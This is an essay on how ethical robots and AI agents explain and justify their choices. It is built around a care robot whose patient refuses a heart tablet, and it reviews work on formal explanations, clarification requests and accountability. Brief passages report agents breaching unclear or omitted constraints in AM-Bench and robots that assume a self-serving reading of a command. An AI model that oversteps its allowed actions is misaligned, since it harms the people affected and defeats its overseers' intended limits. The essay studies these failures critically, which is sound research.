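Choosing one half of each line gives four prime implicants. Two of them include "the missed dose is not bad", which is false in this model, so HERA cannot cite them. It can cite either of the others:

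- Accepting does not cause the missed dose, and it is not bad that her decision stands.
- Accepting does not cause the missed dose, and it does not cause her decision to stand.

The prime implicates are the two lines of the formula. Because the missed dose is bad whatever the robot does, HERA shortens the first line to "accepting does not cause the missed dose". If this were false, the verdict would change.

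That statement also appears in both of the sufficient reasons. Lindner and Möllney prefer reasons that are a necessary part of a sufficient reason, because such reasons are short and to the point. They adapt this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. The robot would report, "Accepting the refusal is permissible because it does not cause the missed dose."

To explain why the do-no-harm principle forbids calling the nurse, HERA negates the formula and repeats the procedure. The sufficient reason is that overriding the patient's decision is bad and calling the nurse causes that override. The utilitarian principle depends on a single comparison, 4 against −4, so that comparison is both a sufficient and a necessary reason. The robot would say that calling the nurse is permissible because it leads to the better outcome.

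Each of these explanations correctly describes how the program reached its verdict, although the verdicts conflict. The utilitarian verdict depends on the values assigned to the consequences. If overriding the patient's decision had a value of −6 and letting it stand had a value of +6, calling the nurse would total −1 and accepting would total 1, so the utilitarian robot would accept the refusal too. The do-no-harm verdict would stay the same because it depends only on whether a consequence is bad.

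Do-no-harm depends on how the programmer writes the equations. In Lindner and Möllney's models, refraining from action never appears in an equation and so never causes anything. The care robot's model follows this convention by treating acceptance as refraining. But a programmer might reason that recording a refusal cancels the later reminders, and write "missed = accept" instead. Under both equations, the patient misses her dose if the robot accepts and takes it if the robot calls. They differ only in what happens if the robot does neither. With the new equation, setting *accept* to false makes *missed* false, so accepting causes the missed dose and do-no-harm forbids both options. One line of the model therefore determines whether the daughter is told that the robot caused her mother's missed dose.

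Lindner and Möllney point out a similar dependence in the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill someone to a track where it would kill someone else. HERA also has a deontological principle, which permits any action that is not bad in itself. The principle permits pulling the lever because the model gives that action a value of zero, although deontology forbids it according to many textbooks. A modeller who thinks that pulling the lever amounts to killing can give it a negative value, and the principle then forbids it. Lindner and Möllney conclude that moral judgement depends on how people conceive of a situation as well as on their principles.

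The method has several limits. Suppose that calling the nurse would leave another patient alone, and the model includes this as a second bad consequence. Either consequence is enough to forbid the call, so neither is necessary, and HERA must give a longer reason instead of a short one of the preferred kind. HERA can also be slow. It explains a simple trolley case very quickly under do-no-harm, but takes several minutes on a desktop computer under the doctrine of double effect, a more complex principle that treats intended harms differently from side effects. That would be too slow at the bedside, but acceptable for an inspectorate asking the next day.

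Some reasons are true but the wrong kind to give. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. "I came because visiting you does no harm" would sound strange to the friend, who expects to hear that the visitor cares. The daughter might find it just as strange if a care robot left her mother without heart medicine and its only reason was that it had not caused her mother to miss the dose.

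### Arguments that attack each other

HERA applies a single principle that someone has chosen in advance. Argumentation methods instead start from conflicting considerations and work out which to accept. An argument consists of a conclusion and the assumptions that support it. One argument *attacks* another if, for example, its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks that argument.

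Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, apply this method to an eldercare robot. In their main example, the robot has reminded a patient to take her medication and she has refused. Its options include warning her that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer at once, and looking for another task. The robot scores each action from −2 to 2 on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative ones for violating it. These three actions differ on four of the duties:

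| | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The system compares the actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses. Each clause states how much better an action must be on some duties, and how much worse it may be on others, to count as preferable. Under the fifth clause, an action is preferable if it is at most one point worse on readiness and at least as good on every other duty. Warning meets this condition when compared with notifying, because it scores higher on autonomy and the same on every other duty.

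The argument for notifying the overseer depends on the assumption that the consequences of notifying are acceptable. The fifth clause, together with the assumption that the consequences of warning the patient are acceptable, implies that those of notifying are not. Only an argument against warning could defeat this counterargument, and there is none because no clause ranks another action above warning. The robot therefore warns the patient. If asked why it did not notify the overseer, it can reply that a warning protects the patient from harm equally well and respects her autonomy more.

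The robot's reason for not leaving is more controversial. It prefers warning to seeking another task because the seventh clause favours an action that is at least one point better at minimising harm. The clause limits how much worse that action may be on three of the other duties, but not on autonomy, where it allows a difference of −4, the lowest possible. A robot following this principle would not have accepted "not now" and moved on. The daughter might approve, but a patient who insists on her right to refuse treatment could object that the clause gives her autonomy no weight.

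The clauses came from GenEth, a program that presents ethicists with pairs of actions and looks for a principle that fits all the cases on which they agree. The scores come from a decision tree trained on examples that the project's ethicist provided. The principle also decides cases that no ethicist has considered. The robot's explanations go no further than the clause, and Liao and colleagues leave it to future work to represent the link between the principle and the cases behind it.

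### Jiminy and disagreement among stakeholders

The patient, the nursing home, the manufacturer and the law, as well as ethicists, have a claim to decide how a care robot should behave, and their norms may differ. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), each stakeholder has a software representative that contributes arguments, and the system looks for an agreement among the stakeholders.

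In the example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Under the family's norms, the house should tell the parents and, once it has done so, not alert the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. Under the law, a minor's use of marijuana is illegal, and illegal behaviour should be reported to the police. The teenager argues that the legal norm does not apply to medical use, but this argument fails because the house has observed that the use is recreational.

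Two acceptable sets of arguments remain, one in which the house calls the police and one in which it does not. The arguments for and against calling attack each other equally, so the system breaks the tie by ranking the values behind them, with legality first, responsibility second and health last. Under what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Only the set that favours calling the police contains legality, so the house calls them.

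If responsibility and legality swapped places in the ranking, the same principle would lead the system not to involve the police. Under an alternative "elitist" principle, which compares the lowest-ranked values, the two sets tie because both include health. The outcome depends on the ranking and the method for comparing sets, and no stakeholder in the example argued for either. Liao and colleagues treat the ranking as given. They suggest that certification authorities might set it, or the user if the system is not critical, and they list the choice of ranking as an open problem.

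Jiminy may not always need to decide which stakeholder matters most. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a three-step procedure.

In this 2026 account, the system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If they do not, it combines the stakeholders' norms and tries again. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the context only if this also fails. In the nursing home, combining norms might be enough. The patient's norm might be that nobody may make her take a tablet, and the home's norm might be that a nurse must know about any missed heart medicine. The robot can satisfy both by telling the nurse about the refusal without asking the nurse to override it.

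### Explaining why the system did not choose something else

The daughter will probably want to know why the robot accepted the refusal instead of calling the nurse. A *contrastive explanation* answers this kind of question by explaining why a system chose one option over a named alternative.

Krarup and colleagues built a system that answers such questions about a robot's plans. The user names the alternative and an ethical principle, and the system looks for a plan that includes the alternative and satisfies the principle. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle and finds a plan that includes the alternative, to show what is wrong with it. It then uses an extension of Lindner and Möllney's method to extract the reasons for both verdicts, and puts them side by side.

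If the daughter asked about calling the nurse under the do-no-harm principle, the system would find no permissible plan that includes the call. It would answer that accepting the refusal is permissible because it does not cause the missed dose, but calling the nurse is impermissible because it causes someone to override the patient's decision. She could then repeat the question under the utilitarian principle and learn that it permits the call.

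Krarup and colleagues expect users to continue until they understand the plan's ethics or find a plan that meets their own moral standards. This makes the system good for exploring a decision beforehand but riskier afterwards, because a manager who wants to defend what the robot did could try different principles until one permits it. A forum would need to know which principle the robot was using when it acted.

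Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot's principle. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who finished in under three minutes or took more than thirty. Participants read a robot's verdict, and its explanation, on a trolley problem with five people on one track and one on the other. The explanation appealed to deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, and either compared the two options or did not, which made six conditions of roughly 40 people each. Participants then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

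Participants who read a utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than those who read either of the other two explanations did. The comparison with deontology is the most informative, because the robot had permitted pulling the lever in both groups, so the difference cannot have come from participants simply repeating its earlier verdict. But the deontological explanation said only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, and did not mention pushing people. Participants must have assumed that the robot shared their view of pushing. They seem to have understood the form of the principle and filled in the values themselves, which would be dangerous if the robot's values were unusual.

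Contrastive explanations did not work significantly better than the others. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may make the comparison themselves even when it is not stated. Every group in the study received an explanation, so the results show that different explanations lead to different predictions, but not how much having an explanation helps. The study also tested only simple principles on one pair of dilemmas.

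### Recent work on agents with goals and policies

Many practical agents have no explicit ethical principle. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent has beliefs about the world, goals it is trying to achieve, and plans it has adopted to achieve them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents these as a tree that branches from goals into plans and actions. To explain an action, the program looks up the goals the action served, the conditions that made it possible, and the alternatives that were unavailable or that the agent ranked lower.

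Winikoff uses a contrastive question to filter out whatever does not help explain why the agent rejected the alternative. In one example, an agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of borrowing one, only two parts remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, full explanations of more than ten parts kept growing with the complexity of the case, while the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

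Winikoff also analysed responses from 104 people in an experiment. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. A forum sometimes ought to lose confidence in a system, but Winikoff regards these systems as trustworthy and suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

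*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains the choices of agents that follow explicit policies and incur penalty points for violating them. Its example is a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for understaffing a shift is five points plus one for each missing nurse, and the penalty for ignoring a nurse's preference is three. When someone questions an assignment, the program reverses it, makes a new schedule and reports which policies the new schedule violates. For example, it explains that a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February because this would have put his colleague Yanni, who prefers days, on nights.

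Of the 12 people who evaluated two of these explanations, nine said that Howard's made sense on first reading, but five wanted more information, with good reason. According to the explanation, every possible schedule with Howard on the day shift would violate some policy, but the program had not established this. It had stopped searching after five seconds and used the best schedule it had found. A note warns that other schedules might violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. An explanation can therefore include unproven claims even when a program derives it from the model behind its choices.

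Howard might also ask why Yanni's preferences count when the program has no record of his. The explanation cannot help him, because it does not justify the list of policies. Similarly, Merhout and Inclezan explain in their paper that they penalise understaffing more heavily because it threatens the hospital's operations more, but the program does not give the nurses this reason.

### Does a derivation make the choice accountable?

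There is a good case that a derivation can make an agent accountable, because it meets several of Bovens's requirements. It explains the choice by showing the steps that produced it, and justifies it by citing a principle. The forum can check each step and ask what would have happened if the facts had been different. People can rarely account for their own decisions this fully.

But the justification shows that the choice was right only on the assumption that the principle, the values and the model were right. Even if the inspectorate accepts every step of the care robot's derivation under do-no-harm, the daughter can still ask why a robot that looks after sick people follows a principle that never blames it for doing nothing, and who decided this. The formula doesn't contain either answer. An engineer may have left a default setting unchanged, or a manager may have picked the principle from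 a menu.

Extending the derivation would answer some of the daughter's questions. The value-driven agent could cite the ethicists' cases along with the clause, and Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy may need another layer of argumentation to decide which values take priority. However, the new layer would have its own assumptions, and the daughter could ask about those too. It also would not settle who had the authority to adopt the result.

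A defender of these systems can respond that human justifications have to stop somewhere too. A nurse who says that she followed her professional code does not have to prove that the code is correct. This seems right, and it suggests that an unexplained starting point is not in itself the problem. The nurse's answer is acceptable partly because a known body adopted the code, and people can ask that body to defend or change it. Someone would need to be answerable for the robot's principle in the same way. The robot's makers could arrange this by recording who chose each principle and value, when, and why. Jiminy's formal model already labels every argument with the stakeholders who contributed to it, but it has no such label for the ranking of values, which determined whether the house called the police.

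The best reply may be that a forum can use a derivation to work out whom to question, even if the derivation does not answer for anyone. Judging people by their own contributions, as Bovens preferred, requires a great deal of information, and a derivation can supply some of it. A HERA model separates the equations, the values and the principle, and different people may have supplied each. The inspectorate should question whoever wrote the relevant equation if the robot's verdict depended on treating acceptance as doing nothing, or whoever set the value if the verdict depended on assigning −1 to overriding a patient. The nurse supplied neither, which is worth establishing before a tribunal considers her licence.

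This works only if people supplied those parts. The care robot adjusted its own settings, so a derivation might include a value that nobody chose, and the inspectorate would have to ask who allowed the robot to change it. A derivation also takes its description of the situation as given. The eldercare robot records "refused medication" as either true or false, so some process has to decide whether "not now" counts as a refusal before any moral reasoning begins.

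## What disambiguation can settle and what it cannot

On the night shift, disambiguation could concern the command, the situation or the norm.

The *command* can be ambiguous, since "not now" may mean "later" or "not at all". The *situation* can be ambiguous even when the words are clear. If the patient means "not at all", the robot still doesn't know whether she is confused tonight or yesterday's tablet made her sick. The *norm* can be ambiguous too. "Respect the patient's autonomy" might mean acting on what she says at nine o'clock or on the treatment plan she agreed with her doctor last month.

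Different people can usually clear up these ambiguities. The patient knows what she meant, the nurse may know that the patient has been confused since the afternoon, and the home's managers can say what they meant by their policy. Settling one ambiguity leaves the others open. The robot could learn that "not now" was a refusal and still not know whether the patient was competent to refuse.

### Commands

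When a robot asks a clarifying question, it can mislead people about what it is willing to do. Suppose someone orders a robot to punch Sean, and it asks whether they mean Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. The robot appears willing to punch one of them, even if its moral reasoning would rule out both. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, trace this problem to the order of steps in robot software, which typically generates a question as soon as it finds two possible meanings, before it checks whether the action is permissible.

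They tested the effect on 58 people recruited online. Everyone watched a video in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, told a researcher that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on a laboratory computer. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would find it. In a second video, the researcher asked the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over. In either case, the robot asked whether to do this to the left one or the right one. Participants then gave the same ratings again.

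Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more among people who had seen the "knock over" video. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors of 331 for the robot's apparent view and 310 for the participants' own. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. An earlier experiment, *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, also found both effects, with Bayes factors above 1,000.

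Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the command itself may have changed the ratings in the video experiment, because the two groups heard different commands as well as different questions. A viewer might reasonably think that a researcher who wants a computer knocked over has some reason for it. Viewers also gave their ratings straight after a ten-second video, so the ratings don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

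Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, proposed a remedy, in which the robot applies its moral reasoning to every reading of a command before it speaks. It works as follows:

1. The language software lists the readings that fit the scene. If someone says "get the vase" and there are two vases, the readings are "get the plastic vase" and "get the fragile vase".
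2. For each reading, the robot makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying out the command. The simulation checks whether the plan involves a forbidden action or leads to a forbidden state, and whether the robot is able to carry it out.
3. The robot separates the readings that pass from those that fail, and records why each one failed.
4. If several readings pass, it asks which of them the speaker meant. If only one passes, it announces that it assumes this reading and starts work. If none pass, it explains what is wrong with each.

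In their demonstration, the robot's rules forbid it to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase. When told to get "the notebook", it asks whether the speaker wants the red one or the green one. When told to get "the vase", it says it assumes the speaker means the plastic one and explains that it may not get the fragile one. When told to destroy "the notebook", it says it can destroy neither notebook because destroying things is forbidden.

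To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video of a man who arrives first at the office, decides he deserves a bonus and tells a robot to steal "the cash box". There are two cash boxes. In one version the robot asks which he means, and in the other it says it cannot steal either one because stealing is forbidden. Compared with people who saw the question, those who saw the refusal thought the theft was less permissible (a Bayes factor of 18.7) and that the robot would consider it less permissible (a Bayes factor of 12,924). They also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

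Because both groups heard the same order, this experiment removes the main doubt about the earlier one. But participants gave no ratings before the video, so we can't tell whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it. The first video also ended before the robot had a chance to refuse. Jackson and Williams expect that a later refusal would not have removed the whole difference, because refusing to steal one box does not imply refusing to steal the other.

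The experiment tested only the case in which every reading fails. The care robot raises a more worrying case, in which one reading passes. Suppose the home's rules forbid leaving a heart tablet untaken without telling anyone. The robot would reject the reading "stop offering it", announce that it assumes the patient means "later", and return at half past nine. A patient who meant "no" might feel that the robot had picked the meaning that suited the home. Jackson and Williams chose this design because it saves time for people acting in good faith, but they accept that the robot should ask for confirmation where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences. Asking is surely right on a ward, and it would also give the daughter a record of what her mother wanted.

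Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine should always give reasons for refusing a command, and that people should be able to override some refusals but not others. If a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, nobody should be able to override that refusal. A user could override a refusal that protects only herself, or one on ethical or legal grounds, if she understands which norm the machine will violate and accepts liability. This seems too permissive about the law, because the man in the office could apparently insist on the theft by accepting liability for it, even though the owner of the money has not agreed.

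### Situations

A robot that understands a command perfectly may still lack a fact that would change what it ought to do. It could ask about countless facts, but a busy nurse will not answer many questions. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to choose questions whose possible answers would lead to different moral judgements. In their example, offering someone a cup of coffee is kind if the person is a colleague but irresponsible if the person is a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

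During training, one language model writes a question about a situation. Another generates two answers, a *strengthener* that supports the usual judgement of the situation and a *weakener* that undermines it. The system adds each answer to the description of the situation and passes both versions to Delphi, the model of everyday moral judgement, which gives probabilities that the action is bad, OK or good. The system rewards the first model according to how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so that model learns to write questions whose answers change Delphi's judgement more.

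The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P_w is the set of probabilities after the weakener and P_s the set after the strengthener, the reward is

r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s) = ½ Σ P_w log₂(P_w / M) + ½ Σ P_s log₂(P_s / M),

where M is the average of P_w and P_s, and each sum covers the three judgements. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

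Suppose the situation is "letting a patient skip her heart tablet" and the question is "Does she understand the risk?" The probabilities here are invented:

| | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener: "No, she is confused tonight" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strengthener: "Yes, she explained it to me" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average (M) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The sum for the weakener is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.45) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.1) ≈ 0.66 − 0.22 + 0 ≈ 0.45.

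The sum for the strengthener is the same, so the reward is about 0.45. The question "What colour is the tablet?" has a reward of only about 0.01 if one answer gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

Pyatkin and colleagues had people assess questions about 500 situations. They removed the questions that at least two assessors found irrelevant or uninformative, then asked people to judge each situation and try to think of one answer that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. People could think of both for 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, 37% of those from a system that always asked "why", and 34% of those from a version of ClarifyDelphi without the reward. Plain "why" questions did fairly well, which suggests that people's motives often matter to moral judgement.

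The evaluation also revealed a weakness in the reward. Another system wrote questions beginning with 14 different words and picked the question with the greatest divergence. Its questions changed Delphi's probabilities more than ClarifyDelphi's did (an average divergence of 0.259 against 0.191), but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of them. A question can have a large effect on the model's verdict without seeming important to people. If the model judging the care robot's case had little information about heart medicine, it might give a low reward to the question a nurse would ask first.

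The method also doesn't specify whom to ask. A confused patient may be the worst person to ask whether she understands the risk, and the nurse on the other floor might be able to answer in a few seconds.

### Whether language models ask

A clarifying question helps only if the system asks it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a role played by different actresses in different films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, the models almost always answered them. Even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often.

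Su and Cardie suspect that training has rewarded models for giving answers that people rate as helpful. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026, and none of the questions was moral. But the gap between recognising an ambiguity and asking about it would matter a great deal on a ward. An inspector who asked the robot whether "not now" is ambiguous might hear a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that the robot would ask the patient.

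There is also some evidence from moral cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 12 short moral scenarios, asking them, among other things, what further information might be relevant. In comparisons by 590 people, four of the six did better than non-expert humans on this question. The advantage was small, equivalent to winning about 55% of direct comparisons, but the models were compared with the best human answer to each scenario, which the researchers had picked.

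These scenarios came from published collections and had already been stripped of irrelevant detail. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than humans at finding them. A night on a ward is much more like these new scenarios, and a robot that doesn't notice that a patient's slurred speech matters has no reason to ask about it.

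Agents that carry out whole tasks face a similar difficulty. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions ambiguous or removed them. They varied the goal, the context and the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do, which correspond roughly to the command, the situation and the norm. In one scheduling task, the ambiguous version of the constraint forbade clearly secret material but described the tools for opening people's profiles as resources for the job. Another version omitted the prohibition. The researchers tested five recent models with four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context, in 20,160 runs.

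When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, the agents usually finished the task but violated the constraint. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated what answers could have achieved by replacing each run in which an agent asked something with the same system's results under full instructions. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything the agent needed, so the estimate is generous. By this estimate, clarification would have recovered a good deal of unfinished work but left most of the violations in place, probably because a missing goal stops an agent from working and a missing prohibition does not. If nobody tells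 the care robot that a nurse must hear about missed heart tablets, it can complete its round without anything prompting it to ask.

Better training may help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to clarify either asked about everything or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The researchers trained a model with separate rewards for when and how it asked. It did better than the strongest competing system, which was larger, on three sets of ambiguous questions.

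More questions are not always better, though. On the ward, needless questions would wake patients and teach the nurse to ignore the robot. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a building task rarely asked directly about ambiguous phrases. One builder acted on the words "the same thing" without checking, then found that much of the work had to be mirrored. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, accounts for the burden of asking by measuring the improvement in performance per question.

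These training methods assume that there is a right answer to find. Li and colleagues reward a question if the user's reply makes the known correct answer more probable. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the exchange shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's actual goal. That suits a question like "Did you mean later?", because the patient had a particular meaning in mind. ClarifyDelphi doesn't need a correct answer in advance, but it still relies on questions whose possible answers lead to different judgements. Some moral choices may remain open after every such question has been answered.

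### When reasons do not single out an option

Suppose the robot asks the patient what she means, and she replies that she doesn't want the tablet at all tonight because it makes her feel sick. She is clear-headed and knows that missing one dose carries a small risk. The law and the home's policy both forbid forcing it on her. The robot still has to choose whether to accept the refusal and leave a note for the morning, or call the nurse to talk to the patient about the sickness. Accepting lets the patient sleep and leaves the nurse free to help people who may need her more. Calling the nurse might solve the problem and avoid the risk of a missed dose.

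Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that in many choices like this one, the reasons do not single out an option even when someone has weighed them fully. He starts from the common view that whether a choice is rational depends on how the reasons for each option compare. If one option is better overall, you should choose it. If two are exactly equal, you may pick at random. But following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Kozlovski holds that sometimes neither option is better, yet the two are not equal. Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, who could rationally choose either. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*.

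Underdetermination means that comparing the options doesn't favour either one, whether or not they share a unit of measurement. This is a stronger claim than saying that they lack a common unit. There is no unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Philosophers often test whether two options are equally good by improving one of them slightly. If they were exactly equal, any improvement should make that option better than the other. If the nurse is two minutes closer than usual, that slightly favours calling her, but it doesn't seem to settle whether the robot should. So the options were probably not equal before, and if neither was better, the reasons underdetermined the choice.

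A sceptic can reply that one option really is better and we don't know which. Kozlovski mentions views of this kind, which treat such cases as vagueness, sometimes vagueness due to ignorance. The reply may be correct, but it would not help the robot much. The robot would still need to know how much a night's sleep matters compared with a small medical risk. Neither the patient nor the nurse could supply that as a fact, although each could say what she prefers.

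The robot can always calculate an answer, because any program that scores its options, as HERA does under its utilitarian principle, will give one a higher score or produce a tie. But Kozlovski argues that such scores may measure something that does not exist. He imagines an officer who must decide whether to negotiate with mutinous soldiers who have real grievances or punish them. A program could assign weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate the best response, but he considers such a calculation absurd.

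His argument relies heavily on the reader agreeing that it is absurd. A defender of the program could say that the officer's decision implies some set of weights anyway, so it would be better to state them openly. But weights inferred from a decision only describe what the officer chose and give him no reason to choose it. Similarly, if the care robot's designer adjusts the weights until accepting the refusal wins by 0.62 to 0.58, the numbers record the designer's choice but do not show that it was the better one.

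It is also unclear how common such cases are. Kozlovski thinks they are widespread but leaves it to future research to show this with real examples. Many of the robot's decisions would not be among them. For example, calling the nurse is plainly better if the patient is confused or if missing one dose of her medicine is dangerous. The robot in the original story cannot claim that the reasons were balanced, because it never found out what "not now" meant. A forum should be suspicious when someone defends a decision as a judgement call, and first check whether anyone asked the questions that might have settled it.

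### Who should choose, and what an explanation could say

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing when reasons do not settle which option to take. One is *precisification*, which makes a vague standard more exact by selecting one of several legitimate interpretations. The home might decide that "respecting a refusal" includes not calling the nurse about a single dose. The selection is arbitrary within limits, since the other interpretations are just as legitimate. The other way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. On her view, people shape who they are through these commitments.

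Chang's proposal gives the patient a strong claim to decide matters that mainly affect her own life. She can commit herself to a life with less medicine and better nights. The robot cannot do this for her, and it doesn't seem to have a life of its own to shape. But the patient has no special authority over how the nurse divides time between two floors. That decision affects other patients, so the nurse or the home should make it.

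One option Kozlovski lists is for the system to detect such cases and pass them to a human. This would work well for many systems that give advice, but less well for the care robot, which is deciding whether to disturb the nurse and would disturb her by passing on the decision. It would be better to make the choice in advance. On admission, the home could ask the patient whether she wants a nurse to come if she refuses a tablet at night, and the managers could set a rule for when the nurse is too busy to come.

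When the robot does consult the nurse, it should probably present both options without recommending one. Kozlovski warns that people who find the reasons balanced may be reluctant to challenge a system's recommendation, and may lose the sense that the decision is theirs. The nurse would then be approving the robot's choice in the cases where her own judgement was most needed.

The remaining difficulty is how to explain the choice afterwards. In Kozlovski's example, a meal-planning system recommends a banana instead of a pear "because of its creaminess". The user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, or soft fruit better than crunchy fruit. The system answers no to both and repeats that the banana is creamy. This is a reason to eat a banana, but not to choose it over the pear. The problem matters more when a system recommends giving an organ to one patient over another. If the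 doctor can cite only the chosen patient's age, she has not explained the choice, because other factors favoured the patient who did not get the organ.

Kozlovski allows that such an explanation may be enough for some purposes. It can show that the system did not rely on a bad reason, such as a patient's ethnicity, and this may be most of what a forum needs to decide whether anyone deserves blame. It does much less to help the doctor answer for the choice or to show that the choice reflects her values.

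This seems right about the banana, but the meal planner's explanation is poor even for such cases. It could have included that both fruits were suitable, neither was better, and the system alternates between them. That would answer the contrastive question with a fact about how the system chose, without implying that the banana was better. Kozlovski comes close to this when he says that if designers build in a way to settle such cases, the doctor needs clear information about its trade-offs.

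The care robot could give the daughter an explanation of the same kind: "Your mother refused the tablet because it made her feel sick, and she understood the risk. Accepting her refusal and calling the nurse were both reasonable, and neither was clearly better. The home's rule for such cases, which the manager set in March, is to accept the refusal and leave a note." The robot should not add that accepting the refusal was the best decision. The daughter may be unhappy with the rule, but she can ask the manager why the home adopted it and whether anyone considered patients like her mother.

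## The argument that explanation makes a human responsible

An explanation that the daughter receives in the morning cannot change what anyone knew at nine the night before. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, are interested in explanations that arrive earlier. They consider a human who makes a decision with advice from an AI system, and argue that she can often bear responsibility for it only if she has an explanation of that advice. By responsibility they mostly mean blameworthiness. Their argument runs as follows:

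1. When a decision made with the help of AI wrongs someone and the stakes are high, there should be a person whom it is fair to blame.
2. Often the only person who could fill this role is a human who makes the final decision herself.
3. She is to blame for the wrong only if she meets the epistemic condition, which requires that she was in a position to know what she was doing.
4. If the system is opaque, she often cannot meet this condition without an explanation of its recommendation.
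5. The most suitable explanations give the system's reasons, as a human adviser would.
6. So in many high-stakes cases a human should make the decision, and the system should give her the reasons for its recommendation.

Baum and colleagues qualify their claim with "often" and "many." They present explanation to a human decision-maker as one good way to ensure that somebody is responsible. They think it may be the best or only way in some settings, and they leave room for other ways elsewhere.

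### Herbert and April

The main example is Herbert, who hires managers for a company, and April, a Black woman who applies for a job. If Herbert rejected April because of her race and gender, he would plainly be to blame. But if the company lets a program screen applicants autonomously, and the program ranks her last for the same reason, then no person excluded her, and it is hard to say whom she could blame.

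Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. One is that people who might face blame take more care over their decisions. The other is justice. They compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. April's misfortune came from a system that many people built, bought and used, and she may reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

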